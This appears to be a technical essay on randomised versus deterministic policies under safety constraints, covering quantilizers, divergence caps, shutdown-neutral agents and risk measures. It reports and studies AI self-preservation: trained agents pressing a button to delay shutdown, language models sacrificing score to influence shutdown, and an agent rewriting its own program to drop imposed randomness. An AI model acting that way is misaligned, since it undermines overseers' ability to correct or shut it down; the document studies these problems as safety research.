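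With γ = 0.9, for example, "always a" costs 10, so a budget of 3 gives action a a share of 0.3. Taking a for one step uses up 0.1. If the agent takes a whenever its remaining share is at least 0.1, it does so at steps 0, 1, 2, 12, 47 and so on, counting from step 0. The first five uses cost about 2.9995 in total.

If γ is below 1/2, there are budgets that no schedule matches exactly. With γ = 1/3, a schedule that starts with a has a total cost of at least 1, and a schedule that starts with b has a total cost of at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, so no schedule has a cost between 1/2 and 1. The 1/2 threshold applies to the discount from each visit to the next. If the agent chooses only every tenth step, a discount factor of 0.9 per step becomes about 0.35 per choice, which is below 1/2.

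The agent has to remember the remaining shares, in principle with unlimited precision. An agent with finite memory can follow the schedule for a fixed number of steps and then always take the free action. If γ = 0.9, stopping after 100 steps keeps the agent within the budget and leaves less than 0.0003 of it unused.

A schedule reproduces the occupation measure but not the trajectory distribution. In the process with γ = 1/2, an agent that takes action a with probability 1/3 at each step has an expected cost of 2/3. It starts with a in a third of runs, but any deterministic schedule that starts with a costs at least 1. So no mixture of safe deterministic policies reproduces this agent's trajectory distribution, however much memory the policies have.

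### Choices that the agent cannot undo

Schedules work because the agent can return to an action it passed over earlier. In the original process, where b ends the episode, a deterministic agent's cost is either 0 or at least 1, and a higher discount factor doesn't close this gap. Even with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.9, "always b" is the only safe deterministic policy.

Suppose instead that the costly action ends the process and waiting is free. An agent that waits t steps before taking the costly action has a discounted cost of γᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.3, it can stay within budget by waiting 12 steps, which gives a discounted cost of about 0.28.

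This policy is within the budget, but it takes the costly action in every run. An agent that takes the costly action immediately with probability 0.3, and otherwise waits forever, has a cost of 0.3 and takes the action in only 30% of runs. If the cost represents an accident and later accidents matter as much as earlier ones, the deterministic policy is much more dangerous, and the modeller should not discount the cost. Without discounting, each deterministic policy has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the only safe one is to wait forever.

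Memory is more useful if the agent has observed something random before it makes the irreversible choice, as in the red and green example. In a process with finitely many states and actions, an agent that observes and remembers a single uniformly distributed number can imitate every random choice of any randomised policy, because the number's binary digits behave like independent fair coin tosses.

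### Taking the coin from the environment

One objection is that such an agent still randomises and just gets its randomness from the environment. This is correct as far as frequencies go. An agent that follows the rule "take the harmful action if x is below 0.3" does as much harm on average as one that takes the action with probability 0.3, and an observer who cannot see x cannot tell them apart.

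But suppose the distribution of x changes to uniform between 0 and 1/2. The rule's expected cost doubles to 0.6, while the randomising agent's stays at 0.3 because its coin doesn't depend on x. The deterministic policy is safe only for the distribution its designer assumed.

The rule's advantage is that an inspector who knows x can predict what the agent will do and reproduce any decision afterwards. But given x, the expected cost is 1 whenever x is below 0.3. If the budget has to hold for each x separately, the rule is unsafe and the randomising agent is safe. This does not contradict the theorems, because a separate budget for each x amounts to infinitely many budgets.

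Predictability is a weakness if an adversary can see x too. Suppose a guard watches one of two doors, and a thief who knows the guard's policy picks a door at the same time. If the guard tosses a private coin, the thief picks the unguarded door with probability 1/2, but if the guard follows a deterministic rule based on x, a thief who sees x can always pick it.

For any finite list of rules that the thief might follow, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that the guard has a deterministic rule against which each one succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. For example, if the thief's possible rules are to always go left, to always go right, or to go left only when x is below 1/2, the guard can watch the left door when x is below 1/4 or between 1/2 and 3/4, and the right door otherwise. But a thief who knows the guard's rule can choose the unwatched door for every x, a strategy that was not on the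 list. The Feinberg–Piunovskiy theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, while the thief's choice depends on the guard's policy.

The guard doesn't need a private coin if the thief cannot see x. If the thief sees only the first few digits of x, the guard can base the choice on later digits. So a deterministic policy can be as unpredictable as a randomised one if it uses random outcomes that the agent observes and the adversary does not. A fixed schedule uses no random outcomes, so an adversary who knows the schedule can predict every action without observing anything.

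## Safety requirements that only a randomised agent can meet

A budget usually leaves at least one safe deterministic policy, even if that policy earns little reward, like "never" in the one-decision example, which was always within the limit. Other safety requirements apply to the action probabilities, and a deterministic agent can violate such requirements because its probabilities are all 0 or 1.

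### A floor under every action

A designer might require an agent to take each available action with probability at least 0.05 so that it keeps collecting data about every action. With two actions, the probability p of taking the second must lie between 0.05 and 0.95, so neither deterministic policy is safe. The extreme points of the safe set are the policies with p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, and every safe policy is a mixture of these two.

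The policy p = 0.3 is still a mixture of "never" and "always", but now both components violate the requirement. Under a single budget, a safe mixture had to have at least one safe component.

With four actions and a floor of 0.05 on the probability of each, every extreme safe policy takes a favourite action with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. In a longer process with the same floor in every state, we can treat this noise as part of the environment, so choosing an action means making it the favourite. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, whose extreme occupation measures come from stationary deterministic policies. In the original process, these policies randomise in every state they visit, by exactly as much as the floor requires.

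### Answers that keep a secret

Privacy rules can have a similar effect. Local differential privacy limits how much a person's report can reveal about their true answer. For any two true answers, the probability of a given report under one may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. *Extreme Points of the Local Differential Privacy Polytope* (Holohan, Leith and Mason, 2016) studies the corners of the set of reporting rules that satisfy this condition. It points out that if a rule's usefulness is linear in its probabilities, at least one optimal rule lies at a corner.

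For example, for a yes-or-no question with e^ε = 3 and δ = 0, the set of permitted rules has four corners: always report "yes", always report "no", tell the truth with probability 3/4, and lie with probability 3/4. The two deterministic rules are private only because they ignore the true answer, so a lottery over them gives the analyst no information, and any informative rule has to randomise.

### Quantilizers

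Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximise a utility function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained the motivation in its announcement, *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). A utility function may leave out things the operators care about, so an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market might accidentally cause a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as how people usually act in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With 100 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, it picks one of the ten best, each with probability 0.1. With q = 1 it imitates the reference distribution, and as q shrinks it becomes a maximiser. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more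 a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

The random choice protects against costs that the designer cannot specify. Suppose each action a has an unknown cost c(a), which is never negative, and a reference probability r(a). We know only that the expected cost under the reference distribution is acceptable. We therefore require the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the reference distribution's, whatever the cost function is. This amounts to infinitely many budgets, but they reduce to one cap for each action:

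P(a) ≤ r(a)/q.

If the caps hold, multiplying both sides of each cap by c(a) and summing over the actions gives the required bound. Conversely, if some action a* exceeds its cap, the bound fails for the cost function that is 1/r(a*) at a* and 0 elsewhere. The reference distribution then has an expected cost of 1, but the agent's is P(a*)/r(a*), which is more than 1/q.

A deterministic agent takes one action with probability 1, so it meets the caps only if that action has a reference probability of at least q. In the example, every reference probability is 0.01 and q is 0.1, so no deterministic policy is safe. If one of the 100 actions has a hidden cost of 1,000, the expected cost is 10 under the reference distribution, at most 100 for the quantilizer, and possibly 1,000 for a maximiser.

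We can find the extreme points directly. The safe set contains the distributions that give no action a probability above 0.1. If two actions both have probabilities strictly between 0 and 0.1, we can shift a little probability from either to the other, so the distribution is not extreme. An extreme distribution therefore has at most one such probability. It can't have exactly one, because the others are multiples of 0.1 and the total must be 1. So the extreme points are the uniform choices among ten actions. There are about 17 trillion of them, and each is the quantilizer for any utility function that ranks its ten actions above the rest. (If q were 0.095, an extreme point would have nine actions at the cap and a tenth at half the cap.)

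Every safe distribution is a mixture of these uniform choices, each of which is safe but not deterministic. For example, we can get the reference distribution by dividing the 100 actions into ten groups of ten, picking a group at random, and letting the agent choose uniformly within it.

The agent could take its randomness from the environment, as in the previous section. Suppose it sees a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and uses the first decimal digit to select one of the ten best actions. This deterministic rule meets the caps, and it gives the same protection if the hidden cost depends only on the action. But if the cost can also depend on x, then in the worst case it falls on exactly the combinations of x and action that the rule produces. The rule's expected cost can then be 100 times that of a reference policy that ignores x, making the rule no safer than always picking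 the same action.

### What the guarantee assumes

The protection these caps give depends on the reference distribution. If people evade supervision in one case out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so in one case out of 100. An agent can do serious damage without pushing a goal to its limit, so a smaller q increases both the agent's usefulness and the possible harm.

The argument also assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. Suppose that the ten actions the quantilizer uses each do hidden harm of 90, and the other 90 actions each do hidden good of 10. The hidden effects average to zero under the reference distribution, but the quantilizer does hidden harm of 90. This could happen if ordinary actions often have large indirect effects that cancel out on average. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the reference distribution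 has a guarantee. If instead no action can do hidden harm above 5, a maximiser does at most that much, so there is little need for caps.

### A million small decisions

Caps on single decisions are weaker than caps on whole plans. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each separately with q = 1/8. Each action is at most 8 times as likely as under the reference distribution, but a pair of actions can be 64 times as likely. The expected hidden cost is still at most 8 times the reference value if it is a sum of separate costs for the two decisions, but the factor can reach 64 if the cost depends on the combination. Quantilizing over pairs of actions keeps the factor to at most 8 in both cases.

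With more decisions, the gap can be enormous. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy decides by tossing a fair coin. With q = 1/2, the cap on each action is 1, so the agent may follow any fixed sequence. Suppose also that a computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the resulting file as a program after a million minutes. A deterministic agent could write any program of that length, including a dangerous one that the coin would produce with probability 1/2^1,000,000. The caps on single decisions don't prevent this because they constrain the occupation measure, while the danger depends on the trajectory distribution.

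Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to finite Markov decision processes in which each state has an unknown penalty and penalties add up over time. For a given policy, the worst-case penalty falls entirely on the state with the highest ratio of expected discounted visits under that policy to those under a reference policy. The agent therefore maximises its expected reward minus η times this ratio, where η reflects how much hidden penalty the designer fears.

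The reward and the visits are linear in the occupation measure, so this problem is a linear programme. Kosoy (2018) uses this in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* to compute an optimal stationary policy exactly in polynomial time.

The optimal policy often has to randomise, but sometimes the randomness in the environment is enough. The penalties depend on states, not actions, so an agent can safely take one action with certainty if that action sends it to one of many states at random.

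### A cap on divergence

Another way to keep an agent close to a reference distribution is to cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/r(a)).

An agent's divergence from the reference distribution is 0 if the agent copies that distribution exactly and positive otherwise. An agent that always takes an action with reference probability 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. If the reference distribution makes 100 actions equally likely, any cap below 4.6 therefore excludes every deterministic policy. An agent that chooses uniformly among ten of those actions has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3.

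But a cap of 2.3 on the divergence protects less than the quantilizer's caps, because it also allows the agent to take a single action with probability 0.64 and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 99. If that one action has the hidden cost, the expected cost is 64 times the reference value, whereas the quantilizer's caps limit it to 10 times. The divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, so many small ratios can offset a few large ones.

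A cap on divergence also changes which policies are extreme points of the safe set. Divergence is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different distributions has a lower divergence than the average of their divergences. A distribution whose divergence is exactly at the cap therefore cannot be an average of two others within the cap, which makes it an extreme point, like a point on the circumference of a disc. The only other extreme points are deterministic policies with a divergence below the cap, if there are any. The bound of K + 1 components doesn't apply here, because it requires finitely many linear constraints.

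Developers who train language models on human feedback often subtract a multiple τ of this divergence from the reward. If u(a) is the reward for action a, the best distribution is proportional to r(a)e^(u(a)/τ), so every action that the reference model might take has a nonzero probability.

This works because the penalty depends on the agent's whole distribution over actions. If we instead penalised the agent by τ ln(1/r(a)) whenever it took action a, we would still discourage unusual actions, but each action's penalty would be fixed, so some deterministic policy would be optimal. The divergence equals the expected value of ln(1/r(a)) minus the entropy of the agent's distribution (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices), and the agent randomises only because of the entropy term.

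### Choosing at random when to stop

Some researchers want an agent to randomise because of what this reveals about its preferences. The shutdown problem is how to train capable agents that do not resist being switched off. To address this, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. They define preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one trajectory to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

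They measure neutrality by the entropy of the trajectory length L,

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l).

With two possible lengths, the neutrality score is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time. A deterministic policy always scores 0 in an environment without randomness. The score is an entropy, which is concave, so a mixture of policies is at least as neutral as its components are on average. It can be far more neutral. For example, an even lottery over "always short" and "always long" scores 1, although both components score 0.

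A second measure, usefulness, is the expected share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. An agent can therefore be both fully useful and fully neutral.

The training method groups runs into a series and makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has already chosen it. If the possible lengths number k, the reward in run i is multiplied by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k),

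where N is the number of earlier runs with the same length and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose a series has two runs and two possible lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can, for a basic reward of 1. The first run earns 1. The second earns about 0.949 if it has the same length as the first and 1.054 if it does not. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.949 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin earns 2.001 on average.

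Alternating between the lengths would earn 2.054, but the designers ensure that the agent cannot tell which run it is in. Like the absent-minded driver, it therefore does better by randomising than with any deterministic plan. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one run, every policy with the highest expected return is maximally useful and maximally neutral.

The method was tested on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Agents trained with a conventional reward learned to press the button with probability close to 1. Agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time. They then collected the most valuable coin available, which was worth 3 if they had pressed the button and 2 if they had not.

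The method normally scales the rewards so that both lengths are equally attractive, which a designer may not know how to do outside a grid. So Thornley and colleagues also ran a test without this scaling, in which one length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin of varying value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for all values from 0.1 to 10, which means the agent chose each length at least 11% of the time.

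### From a coin toss to accepting shutdown

An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would not be safe, so the proposal relies on a further step. In the real world, an agent can rarely choose a trajectory length outright, and its actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that having preferences only between trajectories of the same length, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+, which roughly means that the agent never gives up something it values to shift probability between lengths. Resisting shutdown usually requires giving something up, so such an agent would not resist.

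Thornley and colleagues compare an agent without this property to someone who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove this behaviour because it is self-defeating, but they describe the argument as somewhat speculative.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from larger systems. Neural-network agents trained by two standard algorithms were 11% and 18% more useful on new grids than agents with a conventional reward. The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested whether they would give up some of their score at every length to make a later shutdown more likely. The training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The training examples had involved only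 outcomes that were certain, so the models had partly generalised to uncertain ones. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality greatly reduces performance. Suppose pressing a button gives the agent time to collect 100 coins instead of 1. A neutral agent still presses it only half the time, so it collects 50.5 coins on average. It nevertheless counts as fully useful, because usefulness is measured relative to the chosen length. As Thorstad says, the number of lost coins can grow without limit, but with two equally likely lengths the agent always collects, on average, at least half as many coins as a maximiser would.

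How much this matters depends on how often a deployed agent must choose directly between run lengths. Thornley and colleagues accept the loss of coins in the grid because they regard agents that prefer longer runs as risky, and because they expect most real choices to be between uncertain lengths, where neutrality does not require randomising. Thorstad doubts that the evidence for catastrophic resistance to shutdown is strong enough to justify the loss.

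### Would a capable agent keep its coin?

Suppose the 100 actions in the quantilizer example have utilities 1, 2, 3, ..., 100. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected utility of 95.5, while the best action gives 100. If the agent judges its options by this utility function and can rewrite its own program, it gains 4.5 by replacing the random choice with the best action. This is a standard objection in agent foundations, the field that studies idealised models of capable agents. It applies to any safety method that relies on an agent sometimes taking actions it considers inferior.

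A lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the actions it might select, weighted by their probabilities. So a lottery is optimal only if every action it selects with positive probability is optimal, and the optimal lotteries form a face of the set of all lotteries. An expected-utility maximiser therefore has a reason to randomise only if it faces a constraint, as in the earlier sections. It has no reason to preserve a constraint that it can remove.

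One reply is to give the agent a goal for which randomising is the best choice. An infrafunction scores each distribution over actions and is concave, meaning that a mixture of distributions scores at least the average of its components' scores, weighted by their shares in the mixture. Under technical conditions, every infrafunction corresponds to a set of utility functions, and a distribution's score is the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which a mixture's score always equals the weighted average.

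Quantilizers fit this description. Suppose the agent believes that its utility function U is a corrupted version of the true one, V, and knows only that the average error |U − V| under the reference distribution r is at most ε. If the agent chooses actions from a distribution P, then in the worst case the whole error falls on the action a with the largest ratio P(a)/r(a). The worst-case score of P is therefore its expected utility under U minus ε times that ratio.

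With 100 equally likely actions and ε = 1, the true utility of a single action could be 100 lower than it seems. Always choosing the action that seems best therefore scores 100 − 100 = 0. Choosing uniformly among the best 14 actions has an expected utility of 93.5 and can lose at most 100/14, so it scores about 86.4, the highest possible score. Copying the reference distribution scores 49.5. An agent that maximises this score is a quantilizer with q = 0.14, and turning itself into a maximiser would reduce its score by about 86.4.

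### Other kinds of distrust

The amount of randomness depends on how the error may be distributed. Suppose the agent knows that

(Σ r(a) |U(a) − V(a)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε

for some p of at least 1. The set of possible functions V is then called an Lp ball. When p = 1, the error on a single action in the example can be as large as 100. With p = 2 it is at most 10, and as p grows without limit it approaches 1.

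For an Lp ball, the score is the expected utility minus ε times

(Σ r(a) (P(a)/r(a))^s)^(1/s), where 1/p + 1/s = 1.

For p = 1, this expression becomes the largest ratio P(a)/r(a). The best distribution has the form

P(a) ∝ r(a) max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1),

where the threshold b depends on ε. The agent ignores actions below the threshold. If p = 1 it treats all those above the threshold alike, and with a larger p it increasingly favours the best ones. For example, suppose four actions have equal reference probabilities and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that ε is such that the threshold is 1:

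| | Utility 4 | Utility 3 | Utility 2 | Utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| p = 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| p = 3 | 9/14 | 2/7 | 1/14 | 0 |

In the limit of large p, the possible loss is ε whatever the agent does, so it takes the best action with positive reference probability.

The agent also stops randomising if it trusts its utility function enough. In the example with 100 actions and p = 1, always choosing the best action is optimal when ε is below 0.01. An agent that can learn the true utility function may therefore end up as a maximiser.

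### After the coin has landed

The agent must also go through with the action it draws. Suppose it picks uniformly among the best 14 actions and draws the one with utility 90. If it rescored its options, taking this action would score 90 − 100 = −10, while a new draw would score 86.4. It would draw again, and the same reasoning would apply after every draw.

To avoid this, the agent has to keep considering what its policy would have done if the draw had come out differently. The other 13 outcomes limit how much a single error can matter, even though they did not happen. Taking the drawn action keeps the overall score at 86.4. Drawing again would reduce it to 86.1, and switching to the best action would reduce it to 79.9, because that action would then have a total probability of 2/14.

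For any infrafunction, a rule of this kind keeps the agent's goal stable. After each history, the agent adjusts each utility function in its set by how well its policy does on that function in the branches that did not occur. Judged from the start, the agent then provably never does better by adopting a different goal.

The drawback is that the right action depends on events that never happened. If the agent's policy already does well on some of the utility functions in other branches, the agent can largely ignore those functions in the present branch. Two agents with the same history and options may therefore have to act differently because they would have acted differently in other branches.

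### Doubts about making randomness essential

Some researchers would prefer to limit optimisation without relying on chance. They worry that an agent that rates a definite action as bad, but a lottery over similar actions as good, may behave erratically when it becomes part of a larger system.

Others question the reliance on the worst case. The agent still maximises a score, though a different one, so its caution depends on having the right set of utility functions. If the set leaves out the error that occurs, the guarantee no longer holds. One suggestion is to consider the worst 10% of the possible utility functions instead of the single worst, but it is unclear whether this would produce the same caution.

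A concave score can also represent a willingness to compromise. Suppose an agent serves two people, one who wants outcome a and one who wants b. Each person's utility is the probability of getting what they want, and the agent's score is the geometric mean of the two utilities. Choosing either outcome for certain scores 0, while tossing a fair coin scores √(1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. The agent randomises to be fair to both people, without distrusting either utility function. The arithmetic mean would be 1/2 for any lottery over a and b, so an agent scored that way would have no reason to toss the coin.

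The agents that Thornley and colleagues propose avoid the objection in another way. They lack preferences between different lengths, so no single utility function describes their choices, and the argument about optimal lotteries does not apply. Such an agent gains nothing by replacing its random choice of length with a fixed one, but it also loses nothing. It therefore has no incentive to stay neutral, whereas a concave score would give it one.

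Neutrality also does not rule out building other agents that are not neutral, if doing so helps at every trajectory length. But exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and creating a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a separate training process. A neutral agent would have no reason to spend resources on hiding the project just to postpone its own shutdown, which should make the project easier for people to notice.

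## Who bears the risk when a mixture is safe only on average

In the one-decision example, the lottery selects "always" with probability 0.3 and "never" with probability 0.7. Its expected cost meets the budget of 0.3 only before the draw. Afterwards, the expected cost is 1 if the lottery selected "always" and 0 if it selected "never".

This is awkward for an operator who inspects the selected policy, because "always" exceeds the budget. If the operator redraws until a policy passes, they will end up with "never", which has zero reward. To keep the lottery's expected reward of 0.3, the operator has to agree in advance to deploy the selected policy even if it fails the inspection. An agent that tosses its coin at the moment of decision passes, because its expected cost is 0.3 until it acts. The people it might harm face the same risk either way, so the timing of the draw matters only if someone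 can act on the result.

### One draw for many copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the agent, and each copy makes the decision once for a different user. The company can hold one draw for all the copies or a separate draw for each. Each user faces a 0.3 probability of harm in both cases, but the total harm varies far more with a single draw:

| | One shared draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
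| Expected number of harmful actions | 300 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 458 | 14.5 |
| Probability of more than 400 | 0.3 | less than one in a billion |
| Probability of none | 0.7 | practically 0 |

Whether a shared draw or separate draws are worse depends on how the harms add up. If hospitals can treat 400 injured people but not 1,000, the shared draw is much more dangerous. But if each harmful action leaks the same secret, leaks after the first add no harm. Separate draws then make a leak practically certain, while the shared draw avoids it with probability 0.7. Both arrangements have the same expected number of harmful actions, so a budget on that number either allows both or rules out both.

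Copies of a deterministic policy can also fail together. Suppose each copy takes the harmful action when it sees a number x below 0.3. The copies act as if they had separate random draws if their values of x are independent, but they all take the harmful action at once if they see the same low x, such as a market price.

The risk can also fall on different people without changing the expected total. Suppose 1,000 people each send a different request, and a full answer harms the sender. An agent that always answers the same 300 requests harms those 300 people and no one else. If it instead answers each request with probability 0.3, everyone faces the same 30% risk. Choosing 300 requests at random in advance also gives everyone a 30% risk, but fixes the number of people harmed at 300. After the draw, the risk again falls only on 300 identifiable people.

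### Long-run averages

If an agent makes the same decision repeatedly, we can judge it by its average cost per step over an infinite run. Suppose one action has cost 1, the other has cost 0, and the permitted average is 0.3. An agent that takes the costly action with probability 0.3, independently at each step, has an average of 0.3 on almost every run, by the law of large numbers. An agent that randomises only once, at the start, and then takes the costly action always (with probability 0.3) or never has an average of either 1 or 0. The expected average is 0.3 for both agents, but only the first satisfies a sample-path constraint, which requires the average to stay within the limit with probability 1.

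Under this constraint, the first agent is a mixture of safe deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy is a fixed sequence of actions, and almost every sequence the agent can produce contains the costly action in 30% of steps. The mixture includes the unsafe policy "always" only if we use the lottery that matches the agent's expected average but not its trajectory distribution. If only the average has to match, we can use a single deterministic policy, such as one that takes the costly action in three of every ten steps.

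Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compare the two kinds of limit. The two are equivalent for some classes of process, but for many others they permit different policies and have different optimal policies. For example, suppose an agent waits in a free state and can move at any time to a state where it earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. If the expected average cost may be at most 0.3, the agent can move at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise wait forever, which gives an expected average reward of 0.3. A stationary policy can meet this limit only by never moving, and so earns nothing, because an agent with any fixed positive probability of moving at each step eventually moves with probability 1, and its average cost is then 1. Under the sample-path constraint, the agent is not allowed to move under any policy.

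The result changes if the agent can return. Ross and Varadarajan prove that nearly optimal stationary policies exist under a sample-path constraint if the agent can get from any state to any other and some policy meets the constraint. Suppose, in the example, that a move in either direction incurs no cost but has a reward of −1. An agent that leaves the free state with probability 0.003 at each step and the costly state with probability 0.007 spends 30% of its time in the costly state, and its average reward is about 0.294. Scaling both probabilities down brings the reward closer to 0.3 because the agent moves less often, but no stationary policy reaches 0.3 exactly. The sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), shows that in every finite process where some policy meets the constraint, some stationary policy is nearly optimal.

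These stationary policies may have to randomise. Altman and Shwartz (1993), in *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, instead propose alternating between stationary deterministic policies, switching whenever the process reaches a chosen state. In the earlier sensor example, one policy transmits every second step and the other every third. If the sensor switches policies after each transmission, it transmits twice every five steps, an average of 0.4 transmissions per step, which is the same as under the coin-tossing policy.

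*Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) explains why such schedules work. Under certain conditions, including that every stationary policy settles into a single recurring set of states, long-run costs depend only on the fraction of visits to each state on which the agent takes each action. The agent can produce these fractions by choosing actions at random or by counting how often it has taken each one in each state. Counting also helps when the agent must learn how the process works, because the agent can adjust its later choices as its estimates improve.

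A limit on the long-run average does not constrain any finite period. An agent can take the costly action for its first million steps and still have a long-run average of 0.3.

### When a mixture of safe policies is unsafe

When safety is defined by a budget, such as a limit on the probability of an accident, a mixture of safe policies is always safe. But some other measures of risk can be higher for a mixture than for any of its components.

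A cap on variance, for example, doesn't always give a convex safe set, so the Krein–Milman and Choquet theorems may not apply. A policy whose cost is always 0 and a policy whose cost is always 10 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of them has variance 25. In general, the variance of a mixture is the average of the components' variances plus the variance of their expected costs.

In a process where only the agent introduces chance, every safe policy is still a mixture of safe deterministic ones, because every deterministic policy has variance 0. But some mixtures of these deterministic policies are unsafe, because their variance exceeds the cap.

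Adding the mean to the variance doesn't solve the problem. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes a method that limits the mean of the highest cost in any state plus a multiple of its variance. If the multiple is 1, a policy whose cost is always 0 scores 0 and one whose cost is always 10 scores 10, but their even mixture scores 5 + 25 = 30.

A variance cap can lead an agent to seek losses. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with variance 25. If the agent instead incurs a second-stage cost of 20 whenever the first stage costs 0, the total is always 20, with variance 0. Any cap below 25 rules out the first plan, so the agent has to choose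 the second, which raises the expected cost from 15 to 20.

Another common measure is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Suppose this average is capped at 5. A policy whose outcome is always 5 meets the cap. So does a policy with a 1% chance of 50 and a 99% chance of 0, because its worst 10% of outcomes consist of 1% at 50 and 9% at 0. In an even mixture of the two, the worst 10% consist of 0.5% at 50 and 9.5% at 5, so their average is 7.25, which is above the cap.

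A formula explains the increase. The average of the worst 10% is the smallest value of

b + 10 × E[max(cost − b, 0)]

over all numbers b. The best choice is b = 5 for the first policy and b = 0 for the second, but the mixture has to use the same b for both. Its score is therefore at least the average of the components' scores.

When finance textbooks call this measure convex, they are referring to averaging the costs within each outcome, as an investor does by holding two assets. If the agent incurred half of each policy's cost on every run, it would always incur 2.5, with a 1% chance of another 25, and the worst 10% of runs would average 5. Under a lottery over policies, each run instead incurs the full cost of the policy drawn.

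The randomness can also come from the environment. Suppose a coin toss outside the agent's control determines whether it faces a certain cost of 5 or a 1% chance of a cost of 50. The plan violates the cap when assessed before the toss, but meets it when assessed afterwards, whichever way the coin lands. Chow and Pavone give a similar example with only one possible policy, which is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every state that can follow.

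### How a budget links separate branches

Budgets avoid this problem with mixtures, but they make the harm permitted in one branch of a process depend on what happens in the others. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that this dependence can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it reaches. Dynamic programming relies on this principle because it solves the last decisions first and works backwards.

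Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where the agent has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, the agent reaches a state y and chooses between action a, which earns 10 per step, and action b, which earns 20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 12.5%. Taking b would bring it to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent has to take a, giving up reward to compensate for a region that it has already avoided. An agent that started at y would take b, because 10% is within the limit.

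The dependence can also work the other way. In another of their examples, a person has a small chance of winning a lottery and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. Suppose the chance of winning is 1%, and a person who doesn't win is broke 20% of the time. The non-winning case then contributes 19.8 percentage points to the expected total. A winner who squandered everything and was broke forever would add only 1 point, so the 30% limit permits this, but only because winning was so unlikely.

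Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal in each state it reaches if we adjust the limit there. In Haviv's example, the limit at y becomes 5%, because the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. Chow and Pavone make this adjustment part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns an allowance to each possible next state. Dynamic programming then works again, but the agent has to remember an allowance that depends on branches it did not enter.

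Alternatively, the agent could maximise reward minus a fixed penalty per unit of harm. The penalty is the same in every branch, so ordinary dynamic programming works. But the penalty alone does not determine the probabilities to randomise with. In the one-decision example, "always" is optimal if the penalty is below 1, and "never" is optimal if it is above 1. At exactly 1, all probabilities are equally good, and only the budget determines the choice of 0.3.

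Haviv recommended sample-path constraints, under which a policy is permitted at the start exactly when it is permitted in every state it can reach. Piunovskiy (2006) similarly shows in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* that dynamic programming can handle a limit on the discounted cost of almost every run. The remaining allowance then depends only on the costs already incurred in that run.

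But in Haviv's example, no policy meets the 12.5% limit on almost every run, because half the runs enter the region with 20%. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest constraining only the regions that the agent's decisions can affect. If we drop the limit on the region without choices, the agent can take b at y.

### Limits on the average or on each run

Developers of language models face the same choice. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful responses are and another to score how harmful they are. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

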